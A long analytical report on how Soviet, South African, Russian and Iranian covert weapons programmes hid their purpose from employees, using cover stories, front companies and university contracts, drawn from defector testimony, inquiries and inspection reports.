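Popov describes at least four levels of official knowledge. At the first, staff heard an "open legend" that there was no weapons programme and that the institute did academic research. At the second, they heard a "closed legend" that there was secret military work but that it was strictly defensive. People at the third level learned the true purposes of some programmes. Those at the fourth learned more about individual programmes and how they fitted together. Popov saw fourth-level documents only once, and thought the government had a still fuller account.

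The closed legend, that the work was defensive, was probably the most useful of these stories. Guards, pledges and visiting officers would make any intelligent person doubt that an institute was purely academic, and this legend explained all of them. Someone who had seen through the first story could feel trusted with a secret and stop looking. Some real defensive work also supported the legend, such as the project Popov ran at Vector on an antiviral drug intended to protect troops. The Insider's *We were told we were developing antidotes* describes the same explanation being used much later at the Russian company Silver Pharm.

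Many employees were not told even the defensive story. Alibek and Handelman write that the workers who ran the pesticide plant at Omutninsk knew nothing of the real purpose of the young officers' training. The workers took the officers for pampered graduates and made them scrub floors. The officers also had to pass as civilians. Alibek's commander scolded him for arriving in uniform, and Alibek later carried two internal passports, one of which identified him as a civilian.

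Popov's account of the levels is hard to reconcile with the count of only 30 people at Vector officially cleared to know the offensive purpose. He says he reached the third level early on, when he was one department head among others. Either he was one of the 30, or Vector told more people the truth than it officially cleared.

Alibek believed that only four Soviet leaders knew everything and that Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, was not among them. Neither Karpov nor Nikita Smidovich, a department chief in Shevardnadze's ministry, believed the cover story. Smidovich answered "I'm not stupid" when Alibek assured him that Omutninsk made biopesticides.

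From about 1988 the managers had to prepare for foreign inspectors, which made it harder to keep the truth from their own staff. They issued a manual that answered every question a visitor might ask about a room or a machine, and workers had to memorize the answers. The manual may have helped to deceive visitors, but a technician who is ordered to memorize why a machine is in the room will naturally wonder what the real reason is. Some employees must have realized that there was something to hide.

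### Why people stayed after they knew

Learning the truth in stages made each new fact easier to accept. Alibek had agreed to secret defence work before he heard about the treaty, and had heard about the treaty before he handled a dangerous organism, so no step was large compared with what he had already accepted. If the colonel in Tomsk had described the whole job, at least some of the five graduates might have refused. Once they were at Omutninsk, refusing would have meant breaking with the army as well as turning down an offer.

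The pledge of secrecy stopped leaks, but it also cut people off from advice. Alibek could not tell his father what was troubling him, so his father and the marshal treated the request as a son's duty to an ageing parent. His wife grew tired of hearing that he did "secret work" and stopped asking. He could talk only to colleagues, who had made the same choice he had.

The state also paid well. As first deputy director, Alibek earned as much as a government minister. Scientists had budgets and foreign equipment, including instruments from the United States, Britain, Japan and France at the new laboratory in Berdsk. Loyalty weakened when the money ran out. Popov told Orent that being a scientist in Russia was miserable, with no money and no status, and he left in the year after the Soviet Union collapsed.

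Patriotism made the rewards easier to accept, since a scientist who believed the KGB could think of the work as protecting the country. Those who stopped believing still had reason to fear the KGB. Alibek did not dare to confront it when he wanted to leave in 1975. After Pasechnik defected, one Biopreparat official proposed at a meeting that someone should kill him, and a KGB colonel ended the discussion without ruling it out. Alibek says no scientist or technician had defected from the agency before Pasechnik. Fear of the KGB can explain why people didn't defect or talk, but not why Alibek worked so hard or why Popov remembered Vector as exciting.

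The longer people stayed, the more they had to lose by questioning the work. A biologist who concluded after ten years that it was criminal would also be condemning ten years of their own life. None of the four says this directly, but it would help to explain why Popov's suspicions in 1979 had so little effect.

### How far to trust the accounts

Defectors have a reason to say they were deceived, because their new country will more readily trust a victim of a lie than a willing weapons scientist. Alibek's admission that he doubted the defensive story in the first ten minutes is therefore more credible than a claim of innocence would have been. Popov's remark about England is credible for the same reason, since it also counts against him. Pasechnik's claim that he did not know about the breach of the treaty is the least believable statement in any of the accounts, because it is the most convenient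 for the person making it.

Some researchers may have known that they were working on a weapon and still wrongly believed that the treaty allowed it. Popov said that many of the agents in one of the later programmes would be very dangerous but not illegal. The journal's editors added a note saying he was wrong. According to Alibek and Handelman, leading scientists had used the same argument to win funding from the party.

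All four men were at least department heads, so none of these accounts comes from a plant worker or junior technician. Alibek said that workers at Omutninsk knew nothing, but he had no way of knowing what they suspected. He made a more cautious claim about his driver, who took him to secret meetings for years without showing curiosity. Alibek supposed that the man had drawn his own conclusions from scraps of conversation.

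Many production workers and support staff probably didn't know about the weapons work, especially in factories that routinely made real civilian products. Most scientists probably knew or soon found out. Alibek had doubts on the first day, and Popov says that anyone at Vector could tell something was going on. Pasechnik may have believed for several years that his institute was civilian, but if so he was the exception among the four. Once the scientists knew, they were mostly missing details, and they did not always want them. Alibek writes that when officers asked him at a 1988 meeting to help plan the arming of missiles, they didn't say which cities the missiles would hit, "and I didn't ask".

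## Testimony from private companies used as cover in South Africa and Russia

Biopreparat was a state agency in a country with almost no private employers, so South Africa's Project Coast and the Russian company Silver Pharm are closer precedents for a commercial laboratory. In both, the employer was a private company, at least on paper, and former employees have described what managers told them.

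Project Coast was the South African Defence Force's chemical and biological weapons programme under apartheid. It began in 1981 and officially ended in 1995. Gould and Folb (2002) conclude in *Project Coast*, a history for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, that the programme's products were mainly for assassinating opponents and controlling crowds. The programme used three front companies. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) did the biological work, and Infladel handled the money. Wouter Basson, a military doctor, ran the project.

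The South African companies hid the army's role and, like Biopreparat, let their scientists stay in touch with colleagues abroad. Gould (2005), in *South Africa’s chemical and biological warfare programme 1981*, adds that the companies made it easier to buy equipment under sanctions and could pay scientists more than the military hierarchy allowed.

### Recruitment through colleagues

To start Delta G, Wouter Basson approached Willie Basson (no relation), the head of chemistry at his old university in Pretoria. He spoke vaguely of a chemical threat to South Africans, said stockpiles had turned up in Mozambique and Angola, and asked for a proposal for a chemical defence facility. The army's Surgeon General got permission from the head of the university. The professor soon had three young scientists working on the plan and received instructions to recruit more. Qualified conscripts and special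 forces doctors also joined the company.

RRL grew in a similar way. Its first managing director, Daan Goosen, was a veterinarian who ran an animal research centre at a Pretoria hospital, and he brought in colleagues he trusted.

One of them, Schalk van Rensburg, needed more persuading. In June 1998 he described his recruitment to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the body that investigated apartheid-era abuses. He had been at the Medical Research Council in Cape Town, studying the causes of disease among poor rural people, when Basson came to talk about soldiers on the border who had fallen ill from unknown poisons. Van Rensburg turned down two approaches. But money for basic research was running short, and Goosen then flew to Cape Town with an attractive plan for a laboratory that would test products for drug companies and do some confidential work for the army. Goosen said openly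 that it would begin as a military front. Van Rensburg, a known liberal, reasoned that "there surely can't be anything very sinister if they ask a chap like myself."

RRL found its scientists mostly through personal contacts, even though it operated openly. Van Rensburg called it "an advertised institute", with brochures for its commercial services and visitors from all over the world.

### What the directors knew

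Goosen testified at Basson's later trial that he had known from the start that RRL was to develop biological weapons. Van Rensburg, who joined in August 1984, said he had expected defensive work but realized within two weeks that it was offensive, because he heard colleagues claim to have murdered a young conscript who supported the African National Congress (ANC), then a banned opposition movement. He also said that Goosen, at a directors' meeting, had passed on a warning that anyone who let the side down was dead.

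Van Rensburg stayed for more than seven years. He told the commission that he had feared for his life and had hoped to limit the damage from inside. He had reasons to present himself well, since he was applying for amnesty and had fallen out badly with Goosen's successor, Wynand Swanepoel, who forced him to leave. Swanepoel's lawyer disputed many parts of his evidence. But his admission that he understood the work after two weeks is probably true, since a later date would have made him look better.

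The commercial cover gave Van Rensburg information about the secret projects that he might not otherwise have had. RRL wanted to tell customers that an ethics committee had approved every animal study, so proposals for covert studies also went to the committee, which he chaired. But he had to argue for access to the high-security laboratory and got inside only two or three times, always by arrangement.

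Other directors preferred not to know too much. Goosen said that he and his colleagues agreed early on never to ask for details of intended victims. Some time after the mid-1980s, André Immelman, the head of research, began to doubt that the work was legitimate. Basson assured him that the State Security Council had approved every project, and Immelman accepted this without knowing what the council was. Immelman said Basson also used to tell the scientists that nobody blames an arms dealer for what a customer does with a gun.

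### What other employees knew

Delta G had 165 employees in mid-1987, of whom about 20 were scientists in research, development and production. Gould and Folb wrote in 2002 that "some" senior staff knew they worked for a military front company. Gould's 2005 thesis changed "some" to "most" and added that junior staff often did not know. In this account, even the staff who knew were told of work on crowd control and defence against chemical weapons, not of assassinations.

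The company held no open meetings on technical matters, and scientists had to lock their offices even to walk down the hall. Workers stripped incoming raw materials of every identifying mark and gave them code names. The production manager, Corrie Botha, received instructions for each process but was never officially told what the plant was making. He could often work it out anyway, and most of the staff learned from tearoom gossip what their colleagues were researching.

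Gerald Cadwell, a career chemist, joined the company in 1983 and believed that it made tear gas. He learned otherwise by accident in December 1984, when he was clearing up after a laboratory fire and found a large labelled bottle of a lethal chemical that someone had forgotten to disguise. He later said he "nearly died of shock on the spot".

Lucia Steenkamp, a junior scientist at Delta G, was doing doctoral research related to AIDS. From 1989 she reported on it every four months to Basson, whom her managers had introduced as a representative of Armscor, the state arms manufacturer. She had heard that Delta G's managing director was the defence minister's nephew, but she thought Armscor was just a customer, and that it had paid for her doctorate and classified the results. When Gould and Folb interviewed her in 2000, she believed the work was still classified. They call this naivety, which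 seems a little harsh, because her research was real and a company with a defence customer would normally have some secrets.

Three people at RRL gave different accounts of a project to develop a contraceptive vaccine. Goosen told the commission that the intention was to give the vaccine to black women without their knowledge. Van Rensburg, who supervised the research, said Basson had told him it was for female soldiers in an allied Angolan rebel movement, an explanation he thought silly. The scientist who led the research denied knowing of Goosen's purpose or even that the project was military. If all three were truthful, the lead researcher on a large project knew less about its purpose than the people above her who did none of the laboratory work.

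Managers enforced the need-to-know rule more strictly at lower levels. Under cross-examination at the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (1998), Van Rensburg said directors leaked information to one another because they met almost every day and needed some of it to manage the company. He had not asked what the covert work was for, but Basson told him anyway and was "quite chatty, too much so from a security point of view."

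It is unclear how carefully the companies screened people. Gould and Folb write that all scientists had to sign secrecy documents and go through extensive security checks, which would at least have shown them that the work was linked to the military. Van Rensburg said his own check came only after he had started, and that he made an excuse and never signed the oath. RRL may have been less strict with him because he was a director it had worked hard to recruit.

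By the later 1980s Swanepoel, a dentist by training, gave the scientists so little direction that they chose projects that interested them. RRL's microbiologists added the phrase "has military application" to their proposals for civilian research to get them approved.

### How Project Coast came to light

The employees who knew little about the programme did not expose it. Journalists had reported its existence and the suspicious privatization of its companies, and the Office for Serious Economic Offences was investigating from 1992. Swanepoel later admitted investing 50,000 rand in RRL shares and receiving 4 million rand when the company was privatized. In January 1997, narcotics police arrested Basson on suspicion of dealing in Ecstasy. Soon afterwards, trunks full of project documents turned up at the home of one of his associates.

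Later that year Jan Lourens, an engineer who had worked with both companies, applied to the commission for amnesty. He explained how the programme worked and named his former colleagues. Gould, then an investigator for the commission, writes that she learned of the programme only from his application. She thinks he acted partly out of self-interest, because he expected the secret to come out and wanted to be able to keep working in the new South Africa.

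By this time the army had closed the programme and the ANC was in government, so witnesses had much less to fear from the old security services. Gould also argues that the United States had known enough to detect the programme while it ran, but did not press South Africa to end it until 1993. A cover organization can therefore keep operating after a foreign government has discovered its real purpose, if that government prefers to say nothing.

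The public hearings, held in June and July 1998, concentrated on the apparently offensive side of the programme, according to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Special Investigation into Project Coast*. They therefore recorded less testimony from people who did only commercial or defensive work. Gould later conducted more than 50 interviews and found that the scientists' memories were influenced by how they wanted to appear. She checked their accounts against one another and against the documents.

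In April 2002 the Pretoria High Court acquitted Basson of all charges. He denied supplying poisons for assassinations, and the judge found several prosecution witnesses unreliable. In May 2026 Frank Chikane, a clergyman who survived a poisoning, told an inquiry that Basson could have been charged over the programme's atrocities, according to Daily Maverick's *Wouter Basson could have been charged for atrocities* (2026).

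### A job advertisement in St Petersburg

Nadezhda Zavyalova was a veterinarian in St Petersburg who had left clinic work because of the low pay. By her account, her husband saw a listing in 2012 for a secretary at Silver Pharm on Avito, a Russian classified-advertising site. When the company learned about her training, it offered her a job as a junior research associate instead.

She told The Insider, which published her account in June 2026, that the interview took place in a laboratory building after working hours. She understood that the interviewer came from the Kirov Military Medical Academy, not the company. He glanced at her diplomas, showed her round one floor and told her when to start. The company said it was developing antidotes for victims of chemical attacks. "I thought I was getting a job at a pharmaceutical company," she said.

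She worked there until 2014 without a security clearance. Her managers once discussed getting her a low-level one, but she wasn't keen because she wanted to travel abroad.

Looking back, she could list many things that did not fit an ordinary drug company:

- The company made no medicines.
- Officers from the military academy worked there and gave the junior staff orders.
- They left with what the staff called "classified" briefcases and came back with new substances to test.
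- One team worked separately, in its own laboratories.
- Older men who never gave their names walked straight to her supervisor's office and left again.
- She never learned what was in the main building. When she asked a colleague, an officer walking behind them told her she didn't need to know.

The most revealing sign was that some clients expected the antidote to fail, which a colleague would sometimes let slip. Zavyalova says the staff knowingly distorted results to please clients. A failed treatment can be a useful finding in honest research, but a customer who wants the treatment to fail is hard to reconcile with the cover story.

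She resigned because the pay was low, about $700 a month, and she feared for her health in a laboratory with poor protective equipment. Her supervisor tried to talk her into staying, then let her work out her notice. Nobody seems to have treated her as a security risk. The company let staff take its flash drives home, and she still had one after she left. She eventually threw it away, though it may have been the best evidence she ever had.

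Zavyalova and her husband left Russia in 2022. When she later needed details of her old jobs, he searched online and found that Silver Pharm had closed in 2025. They then read that the laboratory had shared a site with the Defence Ministry's State Research Testing Institute of Military Medicine, which she said shocked her. She believes the other junior researchers knew as little as she did, but is sure the senior ones knew more, because they handled more serious substances, wrote the papers and told the juniors little.

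### How much of her account others have confirmed

Documents support part of her story. The Insider published her employment record, a company profile and a list of government contracts whose customers included the institute and the military academy. It also showed papers and patents by the company's researchers. This evidence makes it very likely that she worked there and that the company served military customers, but it does not establish what the research was for.

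In its headline, The Insider calls the place a laboratory that tested Novichok, the type of nerve agent used against the former spy Sergei Skripal and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Zavyalova does not say that she saw or handled Novichok. Alexander Polupan, a doctor who helped treat Navalny and commented on her account for The Insider, thought the researchers might have been looking for ways to defeat existing treatments, but he said it was unclear for some of the substances whether they wanted to kill the animals or learn to save them.

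Earlier reporting supports the suspicions about the institute, though it does not concern Silver Pharm. In 2020 Bellingcat, The Insider, Der Spiegel and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty reported that Russia had continued to develop Novichok under cover of civilian research. Phone records showed close coordination between the state institutions involved, according to The Moscow Times (2020). The investigation named the Defence Ministry's military medicine institute in St Petersburg (DW, *Investigative outlets claim Russia still developing Novichok*). The Insider also took part in that investigation, so the two reports are not fully independent.

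Russia officially maintained at that time that it had no active chemical weapons programme and had destroyed its stockpiles by 2017, as DW also reported. This general denial came years before Zavyalova spoke and does not address what she said about the company.

She says she did not realize that she was working at a military facility, yet she describes taking orders from military men and knew that the research involved chemical attacks. Like some of Biopreparat's recruits, she knew part of the truth and accepted the explanation that the work was defensive. She also says that most of the time she neither knew nor cared what the substances were. That admission is unflattering, and it seems believable from someone in a badly paid job who mainly wanted to get through the day.

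### Rank and the division of work

In both countries senior people generally knew more, but what employees knew depended as much on their task as on their rank. Delta G concealed what its materials were, even from Botha, who ran production. He handled coded drums and could guess what was in them only because he knew chemistry. Silver Pharm mostly separated people by the work they did. Zavyalova handled animals, diluted medicines, entered data and translated articles. She and other junior staff also worked on experiments with toxic substances, but as she remembers it, only senior researchers worked with the most dangerous ones. Her name did not appear on the papers she helped to prepare.

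Steenkamp had the least to notice, because her project made sense by itself. Botha and Zavyalova both encountered something unexplained, either an unlabelled drum or a building they could not enter. A scientist with a real research question, good equipment and regular meetings with an interested client has nothing like that to notice. Managers who wanted to keep specialists unaware would do best to give them work like Steenkamp's, though the secret programme would have to be able to use it.

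In both Steenkamp's and Zavyalova's cases, having a military customer helped to maintain the cover because it explained the secrecy, the presence of officers and the unusual questions. An AI company with a publicly known defence contract could offer its staff the same explanation.

### What customers and regulators could have seen

RRL's marketing manager took clients on tours, and they would have found little wrong because the commercial and covert projects shared laboratories and many techniques. Staff carried dead animals to the incinerator in black plastic bags because, Van Rensburg explained, American satellites had exposed a Libyan laboratory by spotting wheelbarrows of dead dogs.

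The company looked less convincing as a business. Commercial work never earned more than about 10 per cent of its budget. Van Rensburg thought its security and administrative departments were far too big for a commercial laboratory, and he complained that extravagant redecoration of the directors' offices threatened the cover. RRL did not adopt Good Laboratory Practice, a quality standard for research, until shortly before it was privatized in 1991, and the delay made its services harder to sell. A drug company that asked about the standard could have wondered why such a well-equipped laboratory did not follow it.

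The auditors could see the subsidy, but they were part of the arrangement. Prime Minister P. W. Botha had personally chosen the man who audited the front companies, and the audits did not include a physical check of purchases. In 1991 Van Rensburg and two other directors took their suspicions about the privatization to this auditor, who told them not to cause trouble. Van Rensburg then complained to the Surgeon General and the government's Auditor-General, but mainly about money and staff problems rather than the weapons. An outside investigator might have learned more by following up a complaint about fraud than by waiting for someone to report the research.

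Contractors saw evidence that customers did not. In 1987 RRL hired the engineering firm Foster Wheeler to design a larger facility, which RRL never built. The plans referred explicitly to dangerous pathogens and nerve agents. Gould argues that the consultants must have understood what the facility was for, and she considers their lack of any duty to alert the British government a failure of international oversight.

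The best public clue about Silver Pharm was probably the list of government contracts, although an antidote company would naturally have military customers. A shared address is another possible warning sign. Sayari's *Red Flag Tip Sheet* (2021), a briefing by a company that sells corporate data, identified Russian firms at the same address as a branch of a chemical weapons institute. The United States had put the institute on a trade blacklist but not these firms, so a supplier could have sold to them without any warning. But a shared address proves little, since one of the firms was a joint venture with an American company and another made a detergent ingredient.

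A search of registered addresses might not have exposed Silver Pharm. Zavyalova says the company's registered address was an office in an ordinary four-storey building, where the secretaries and accountants worked. She went there to collect her papers when she resigned. The laboratory was in another part of the city, behind the same checkpoint as the military institute, and she had passed through that checkpoint every working day.

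## Seized documents, inspections and publications: Iran's universities and institutes

Iran denies that it had a nuclear weapons programme. Most of the evidence that it did, and that it moved part of the work into universities, comes from documents obtained by foreign intelligence services, reports by international inspectors, and scientific papers. These sources contain more about how officials planned the cover than about what anyone told new recruits.

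### From the Physics Research Center to SPND

In 1989 Iran set up the Physics Research Center at Lavizan-Shian in north Tehran, under the supervision of a defence ministry institute. Iran later told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the center had worked on protection against nuclear attacks and accidents, and that this work had stopped in 1998. In November 2011 the agency reported instead, based largely on information from member states, that the center had managed an undeclared nuclear programme, and that around 2000 the center's activities had passed into a larger programme called the AMAD Plan, run by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh (IAEA, 2011). Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018) write in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* that AMAD aimed to build five warheads.

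Several states told the IAEA that seemingly private companies had bought goods for AMAD. One of them, Kimia Maadan, also helped Iran's civilian atomic energy organization with its purchases, so a supplier who checked might have found a genuine civilian customer.

In late 2003 senior officials ordered AMAD to halt. American troops had taken Baghdad that spring, and inspectors were asking to visit more Iranian sites. Staff stayed on to write up their results, while equipment and workplaces that might reveal the nature of the work were cleaned out or disposed of. Iran then razed the buildings at Lavizan-Shian, scraped the ground and built a sports complex, saying it was returning the land to the city. When inspectors visited in 2004, Iran would not let them sample the rubble it had taken away.

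Some of the work later resumed under Fakhrizadeh, according to the IAEA's information. At least seven research centres shared it, presenting it as conventional military research and using university laboratories and students. In 2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of the defence ministry's Malek Ashtar University of Technology and merged the centres into it. In February 2011 he moved to a site next door to lead the new Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials).

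Giveh (2024), in *SPND Legal and Budget Analysis*, dates SPND's start to 2010 and says it operated for years without a founding law. Parliament passed one in April 2024, which Fakhrizadeh had helped draft before his assassination in 2020. The law exempts SPND from the national audit office and lets it create its own research institutes and companies. Giveh thinks one aim was to hide its activities from much of the Iranian state itself. SPND's published budget in 2024 failed to keep up with inflation, unlike the budgets of other defence research bodies. Giveh suspects that money was moving out of public view, though a genuine cut would also explain the figures.

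SPND has a public name, a budget line and now a law, so it is not a secret organization, and only its purpose is in dispute.

### What the seized archive shows

In 2018 Israel took AMAD documents from Tehran. Israeli officials counted some 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which they estimated to be about a fifth of the archive. They showed a selection to journalists and to Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington.

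The most useful papers for understanding the cover come from eight meetings in August and September 2003, in which a technical committee discussed how to divide the work of Project 110, the part of AMAD responsible for the warhead. The physicist Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani urged his colleagues to distinguish "overt" from "covert" activities. Another participant explained that "overt activities are those that could be explained as part of something else". A third objected that one line of research had to stay hidden because nobody could pass it off as defensive. The planners also kept covert any work that might leave radioactive traces, because inspectors had found such traces at other Iranian sites that year.

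The committee was sorting tasks by whether they could be given an innocent explanation. Its plan included two university centres, one for applied physics and one for research on shock and explosions. On paper, each would belong to a university or a new institute and have no connection with Project 110, but its supervisor had to be acceptable to the head of Project 110.

According to the minutes, one of the planners said that "the amount of personnel in the overt and covert parts will not decrease", and that each sub-project would supervise both of its parts. Albright and colleagues attribute this remark to a defence ministry official, Mohammad-Mehdi Hadavi. A later study by their institute attributes it to Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, a physicist who was research director of a university laser institute at about that time. If the later attribution is right, a working academic was explaining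 how the cover would operate.

Under this arrangement, the head of a sub-project would know about both parts, while a person hired for the overt part could be given only the innocent explanation. Unwitting staff could therefore do only tasks that made sense as civilian or conventional military research, and trusted people had to do the rest.

On 25 October 2003 Fakhrizadeh wrote that the general aim was to announce AMAD's closure and to carry on "special activities" as scientific development. Four days earlier Iran had agreed with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment.

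Israel chose which documents to release and supplied its translation of the minutes without the Farsi original. The institute had its own translator check the planning document, but warned that some of the archive still needed vetting. The plan also does not prove that anyone carried it out. Bodies with similar names did exist. Iran told the IAEA that an Institute of Applied Physics was at Lavizan-Shian in 2002, a year before the plan proposed to establish one. Several Iranian universities have an institute of that name, so the name was a good cover and the institute is hard to trace.

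A document that The Times of London obtained in 2009 fits the 2003 plan. It is a four-year research outlook, apparently written in 2007 at an "Institute of Physics" that would do some of the research through agreements with universities. It lists Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran as a partner. Its writers avoided openly military language, but other staff were less careful. In another letter, which the IAEA's governing board discussed in 2008, Fakhrizadeh scolded staff for using the real names of military scientists.

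### What inspectors could establish

The IAEA wrote its 2011 and 2015 reports without the archive, relying on more than a thousand pages from one member state, information from more than ten others, satellite images, interviews and its own visits. In 2011 it judged the information to be "overall, credible". Iran had replied to the main set of documents in 2008 with a 117-page assessment, in which it called them forged but confirmed the names of some of the people, places and organizations in them.

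Iran took a similar position in 2015. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed as part of any weapons programme, but confirmed much of what the agency knew about the organizations involved.

Inspectors had some success in testing a cover story at Parchin, a military site near Tehran. Iran said a building there had always stored chemicals for making explosives. In September 2015 the IAEA obtained samples from the building and found none of the compounds that long storage should have left behind. The IAEA rejected Iran's explanation based on the samples and satellite images, but it could not establish what had happened there because Iran had spent more than three years altering the building and demolishing others around it.

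Sampling is little help at a university where the suspicious work consists of calculations, so the inspectors had to ask about publications. In October 2014 they questioned Iran about openly published papers that resembled secret studies described by member states. Iran answered that the papers came from the research of a named person who had written a doctoral thesis on the subject, and it provided the thesis in April 2015. The agency noted that the papers and the secret studies shared some passages and figures.

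The thesis makes Iran's answer hard to dismiss. The papers may well have grown out of ordinary doctoral research, and someone else may have copied from them for a secret study, with or without the writer's knowledge, or the same person may have worked on both. The text alone is not enough to establish which happened. An interview might be, but Iran controlled access to the people. In 2011 it told the agency that one scientist would not be available for questioning, according to an Associated Press report cited by the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

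The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating weapons-related work before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards but "were not part of a coordinated effort". The activities did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies, according to the findings reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. It repeated its main findings on 1 May 2018, the day after Israel presented the archive.

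### Tracing authors to SPND

Academics have to publish to sustain their careers, so a university cover leaves a public record that a closed laboratory does not. In *Dispersed but Not Degraded*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Marshall (2015) used this record to look for people connected with SPND. He began with Iranian papers on subjects that the IAEA had flagged as relevant to weapons, then compared the authors' bylines, CVs and addresses with the names of SPND's divisions in the IAEA's 2011 report.

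Some of the links he found are much stronger than others. Two researchers gave as their affiliation on one paper a research centre that the IAEA later listed as part of SPND. This is strong evidence of where they worked, but the paper appeared several years before SPND existed, so they may have known the centre only as a materials laboratory. Another scientist's CV included a project for a "Center for Innovative Defense Technologies", which differs by two words from the name of an SPND division. The name could be a loose translation, or it could belong to a different organization.

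Other authors gave Malek Ashtar University as their address. Marshall points out that SPND's headquarters stood across the street and that the university had once housed SPND's predecessor. But the address alone doesn't prove weapons work, because Malek Ashtar is a large institution with many kinds of research. The Hoover Institution's *Iran’s S&T Ecosystem* (2025), a briefing for American universities, counts 37 papers since 2015 that Malek Ashtar researchers wrote with colleagues in the United States. Their main subjects were knowledge management in organizations and nanotechnology in farming.

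The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers banned Iran from modelling nuclear explosive devices. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent papers by Iranian scientists and closely examined 157 of them for computer modelling that could help in designing a weapon. They concluded that Iran was probably breaking the ban by spreading the work among universities, including some departments with no previous connection to the weapons programme.

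The survey by Gorwitz and colleagues shows that Iran has many people with relevant skills. It is less convincing as evidence of a hidden plan, because they chose the papers for their subject matter, much of which is common in nuclear engineering. Western universities and institutes use one of the main computer programs involved. Comparing the Iranian papers with papers from countries that have no weapons programme would help to show whether they are unusual. Gorwitz and colleagues suggest that the open papers may be only "the tip of the iceberg", since weapons scientists would protect their most sensitive work. That is plausible, but it would also make the number of papers found a poor guide to how much secret work there is.

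Tracing authors works best when several independent details agree. In 2016 an Institute of Applied Physics signed a memorandum with the Central Tehran branch of Islamic Azad University, a large civilian institution, to equip laboratories, do joint research and help the institute recruit postgraduates. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the institute had an address on the same street as SPND and that their telephone numbers matched. The United States had also identified the man who signed for the institute as the head of an SPND group. Any one of these details might be a coincidence, but together they make it very likely that the institute was a front for SPND.

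The memorandum is also the closest thing to open hiring in the Iranian evidence. A postgraduate could have joined a physics institute through an official agreement with their university. The student would have had to compare addresses and telephone numbers to discover the connection with SPND, and few people do that before accepting a research post.

### Professors in the weapons programme

During its twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, Israel killed Iranian scientists and published the names of eleven. All eleven had worked at SPND or had ties to it, according to the institute, and nine had taken part in AMAD. Ten are known to have held university posts. Five were professors at Shahid Beheshti University, and others taught at military universities or at Islamic Azad University.

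Israel chose these people because it believed they were weapons scientists, so the count shows that senior weapons scientists usually had academic jobs as well, not that a physics professor in Tehran is likely to be a weapons scientist. The institute also looked at eight other people whom Iranian media had listed among the dead, and found no link between any of them and SPND or AMAD in the sparse public records. One, a specialist in artificial intelligence, may have died only because a building across from his home exploded. Even for the eleven, some details come from unnamed government officials.

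The senior men did real academic work in their university posts. Abbasi-Davani published more than 40 papers, supervised master's and doctoral students, and won a national award as an exemplary professor in 2007. Tehranchi supervised dozens of theses and became president of the whole Islamic Azad system in 2018. Both had attended the meetings of 2003, and Israel killed both in 2025. The institute argues that their teaching created a pool of people the secret programme could recruit from when needed.

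Biopreparat's recruits worked for an agency that the state had created partly as a cover, whereas the students of Abbasi-Davani and Tehranchi attended real universities. Most of the students probably never did anything for a weapons programme, but a professor who knew about the programme could watch them for years before deciding whom to approach. This solves much of the screening problem that open hiring creates, because the students would have no reason to think that anyone was assessing them for secret work.

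### What a professor or student on a contract would know

In 2024 a spokesman for Iran's defence ministry said the ministry had contracts with 100 universities and 1,200 technology firms. Gorwitz and colleagues attribute these contracts to SPND, but Giveh, citing the same Iranian news article, quotes the spokesman as speaking of the whole ministry. Giveh is probably right, because he also quotes the spokesman as saying that some organization was needed to coordinate the contracts.

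The Hoover paper counts about 440 civilian universities and 20 military or security ones in Iran, so more than a fifth of all universities would have a contract with the ministry, which buys research on drones, missiles, radar and much else. Even a contract with SPND might concern lasers or acoustics, which an Iranian parliamentary spokesman listed among its fields. A contract alone therefore cannot prove to an inspector, or to the professor who signs it, that the work is for nuclear weapons.

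A professor on an SPND contract would almost certainly know that the customer was military. Since November 2011, the professor could also have read in the IAEA's report that SPND's head had run AMAD. After that date, it is hard to believe that a professor would know nothing of this, unless the contract came through a front such as the Institute of Applied Physics. But the professor would not necessarily know how SPND would use a particular set of results. Someone who wanted the money could reasonably say that the project was for conventional defence, and might well be right.

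Students could know much less. The 2007 outlook provided for hiring graduate students temporarily to do some of the calculations, and Gorwitz and colleagues comment that the students might not have been fully aware of what they were involved in. They also argue that research contracts keep many specialists on "hot standby" for a weapons programme without their knowledge. No student's own account supports the inference that students were unaware, but it is reasonable because a calculation can be a complete thesis topic and a student may never see the contract that pays for it. Lucia Steenkamp's doctoral research at Delta G in South Africa raised few suspicions for similar reasons.

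Some students knew they were working for the armed forces. Iran lets selected graduates do defence research in place of compulsory military service, and Marshall found SPND on a list of places where they could do it. A graduate who accepts such a placement knows from the first day that the work is for the military, but may not know its purpose. The offer is attractive enough that many probably would not ask for details.

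The need for deception also varies by university. The Hoover Institution describes how the 20 military and security universities screen staff and students strictly for ideology and monitor them closely after they arrive. People who pass the screening usually support the state sincerely, so managers there can be fairly open with them about military work.

Civilian universities admit students mainly by their marks in a national examination. They check the backgrounds of professors, but many professors privately disagree with the government. These universities also tend to have better scientists, so the defence ministry has a reason to use them despite the risk. According to the Hoover paper, academics there often embed military projects within their wider research, which also makes it easier to work with foreigners. In one recent case, scientists from the United States, Britain and Australia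 collaborated with Sharif University of Technology on drone research with military uses. If foreign scientists could take part in such a project, a junior researcher in Tehran could easily do so without thinking of it as military.

When a physicist studying in Texas came home to visit his family, Iran arrested him, allegedly because he had refused to work on military and nuclear projects. If the allegation is true, someone had told him enough about the work for him to turn it down. Approaching people directly carries a risk that the outsourced calculation avoids, because a person who refuses can talk about the offer.

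Marshall cites evidence that even senior officials were not always fully informed about SPND, including Hassan Rouhani when he was Iran's chief nuclear negotiator. A negotiator who does not know about secret work can sincerely deny it, as Soviet diplomats could have done if they had believed the cover story.

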